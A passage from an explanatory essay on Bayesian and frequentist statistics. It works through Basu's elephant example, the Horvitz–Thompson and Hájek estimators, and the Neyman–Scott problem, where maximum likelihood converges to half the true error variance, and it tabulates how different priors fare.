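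Some defenders of Bayesian reasoning treat it as a standard for judging methods rather than a set of recipes, and they expect any frequentist method that works to have a Bayesian explanation. In the LessWrong discussion *the trouble with bayes draft*, one commenter asked for a case in which a perfect reasoner, with all relevant knowledge in the prior, would get the wrong answer. The Robins–Ritov problem is not such a case, because a perfect reasoner who thought selection might be related to the answers would not use an unlinked prior. But real analysts have to write their priors down, and in this problem people found which priors work by studying their frequentist performance. An analyst trained only in Bayesian methods might never think to check that performance.

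### Basu's elephants

The Horvitz–Thompson estimator can also give absurd answers. In 1971, the statistician Debabrata Basu told a story about a circus owner who needs a rough estimate of the total weight of 50 elephants. Records from three years earlier show that one elephant, Sambo, was of average weight, so the owner plans to weigh Sambo and multiply by 50. The circus statistician insists on random selection. They agree to pick Sambo with probability 99/100 and each of the other 49 elephants with probability 1/4,900.

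The lottery picks Sambo, as expected. If Sambo weighs 4,000 kilograms, the owner estimates the herd's weight at 200,000 kilograms. The Horvitz–Thompson estimate is 4,000 × 100/99, or 4,040 kilograms, barely more than Sambo's own weight. If the lottery had picked Jumbo, the largest elephant, at 6,000 kilograms, the estimate would have been 6,000 × 4,900, or 29.4 million kilograms. The estimator is still unbiased, because the rare huge estimates balance the usual tiny ones. But its standard deviation is about 2 million kilograms if the other elephants also average 4,000 kilograms.

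Weighting works best when the chances of selection are roughly proportional to the quantity being measured, because the ratio of quantity to chance is then similar for everyone who contributes to the total. The standard error in the survey was so small because everyone who said yes had the same chance of selection. In Basu's story, the elephants' chances have nothing to do with how much they weigh. The story does not contradict the guarantee for large surveys, because that guarantee requires many people and no very small chances.

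A milder version of the problem can occur in large surveys. If all 10,000 people would say yes, the Horvitz–Thompson estimate has a standard error of 0.02 and exceeds 100 per cent in about half of all samples. Ritov uses a modified version of the estimate, due to the statistician Jaroslav Hájek, that divides the weighted total by the sum of the weights instead of by the known population size. This version always gives 100 per cent if everyone says yes. For the circus, it estimates the herd's total weight as 50 times that of whichever elephant the lottery picks, which matches the owner's estimate if the lottery picks Sambo.

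The owner's plan works because it uses prior knowledge about Sambo, but a frequentist can use the old records too. Ratio estimation, an ordinary frequentist method, multiplies the herd's old total weight by the ratio of Sambo's current weight to his old weight, and it needs no prior distribution.

### Half the true variance

Maximum likelihood can also fail when there are many unknowns. In the earlier example, a laboratory measures many objects twice each, and the maximum-likelihood estimate of the error variance σ² converges to σ²/2. The example comes from a problem that Jerzy Neyman and Elizabeth Scott published in 1948.

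Suppose an object has true value μ, and its two readings differ by d and average x̄. Their likelihood is proportional to

σ⁻² exp(−[d²/2 + 2(x̄ − μ)²]/(2σ²)).

Maximum likelihood sets μ equal to x̄, which leaves σ⁻² exp(−d²/(4σ²)). A Bayesian with a flat prior for μ averages over μ. The area under the curve in μ is proportional to σ, so this leaves σ⁻¹ exp(−d²/(4σ²)). Multiplying each expression over n objects and finding its peak gives an estimate of σ², which is Σd²/(4n) for maximum likelihood and Σd²/(2n) for the Bayesian. Since d² averages 2σ², the first converges to σ²/2 and the second to σ².

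Not every prior solves the problem. The table shows where the estimate converges if the true error variance is 1.

| Method | Limit of the estimated variance |
|---|---|
| Maximum likelihood | 0.5 |
| Jeffreys prior for σ and all the true values together | 0.5 |
| Flat prior for each true value, 1/σ for σ | 1 |
| Normal prior for the true values, with its mean and spread estimated from the data | 1 |
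| Normal prior for the true values, with standard deviation fixed at 1 when it is really 3 | 7.0 |

The Jeffreys prior fails because it includes an extra factor of 1/σ for every object. The Fisher information about each true value μ is 2/σ², and the prior uses its square root. These extra factors cancel the factors of σ that come from averaging over each μ, so the posterior peaks in nearly the same place as the likelihood. With one or two unknowns they would hardly matter, but here their number grows with the data. Applying the Jeffreys rule to σ alone, with a flat prior for each true value, avoids the error.

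The last prior in the table has the opposite problem. It allows too little variation between objects, so the excess variation counts as measurement error. Estimating the spread of the true values from the data, as in the baseball example, fixes this even if those values are not normally distributed.

A frequentist can get the right answer without a prior by using only the differences between paired readings, since the true values cancel. The likelihood of a difference d is proportional to σ⁻¹ exp(−d²/(4σ²)), the same expression the Bayesian obtained with flat priors.

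Ritov gives an example that combines paired data with selective observation. An analyst wants to estimate how one measurement on a patient affects another, and has data on two patients from most hospitals but only one from others. Comparing two patients from the same hospital removes the hospital's own effect. A cautious frequentist drops the hospitals with one patient and loses some information. A Bayesian who believes that whether a patient is missing is unrelated to the hospital's effect can use the single patients to learn how hospital effects vary. This makes the estimate more precise if the belief is true and biased if it is false. The Bayesian can guard against the bias by letting the effects of hospitals with one patient have a different distribution from those of hospitals with two, but then the single patients no longer help with the estimate.
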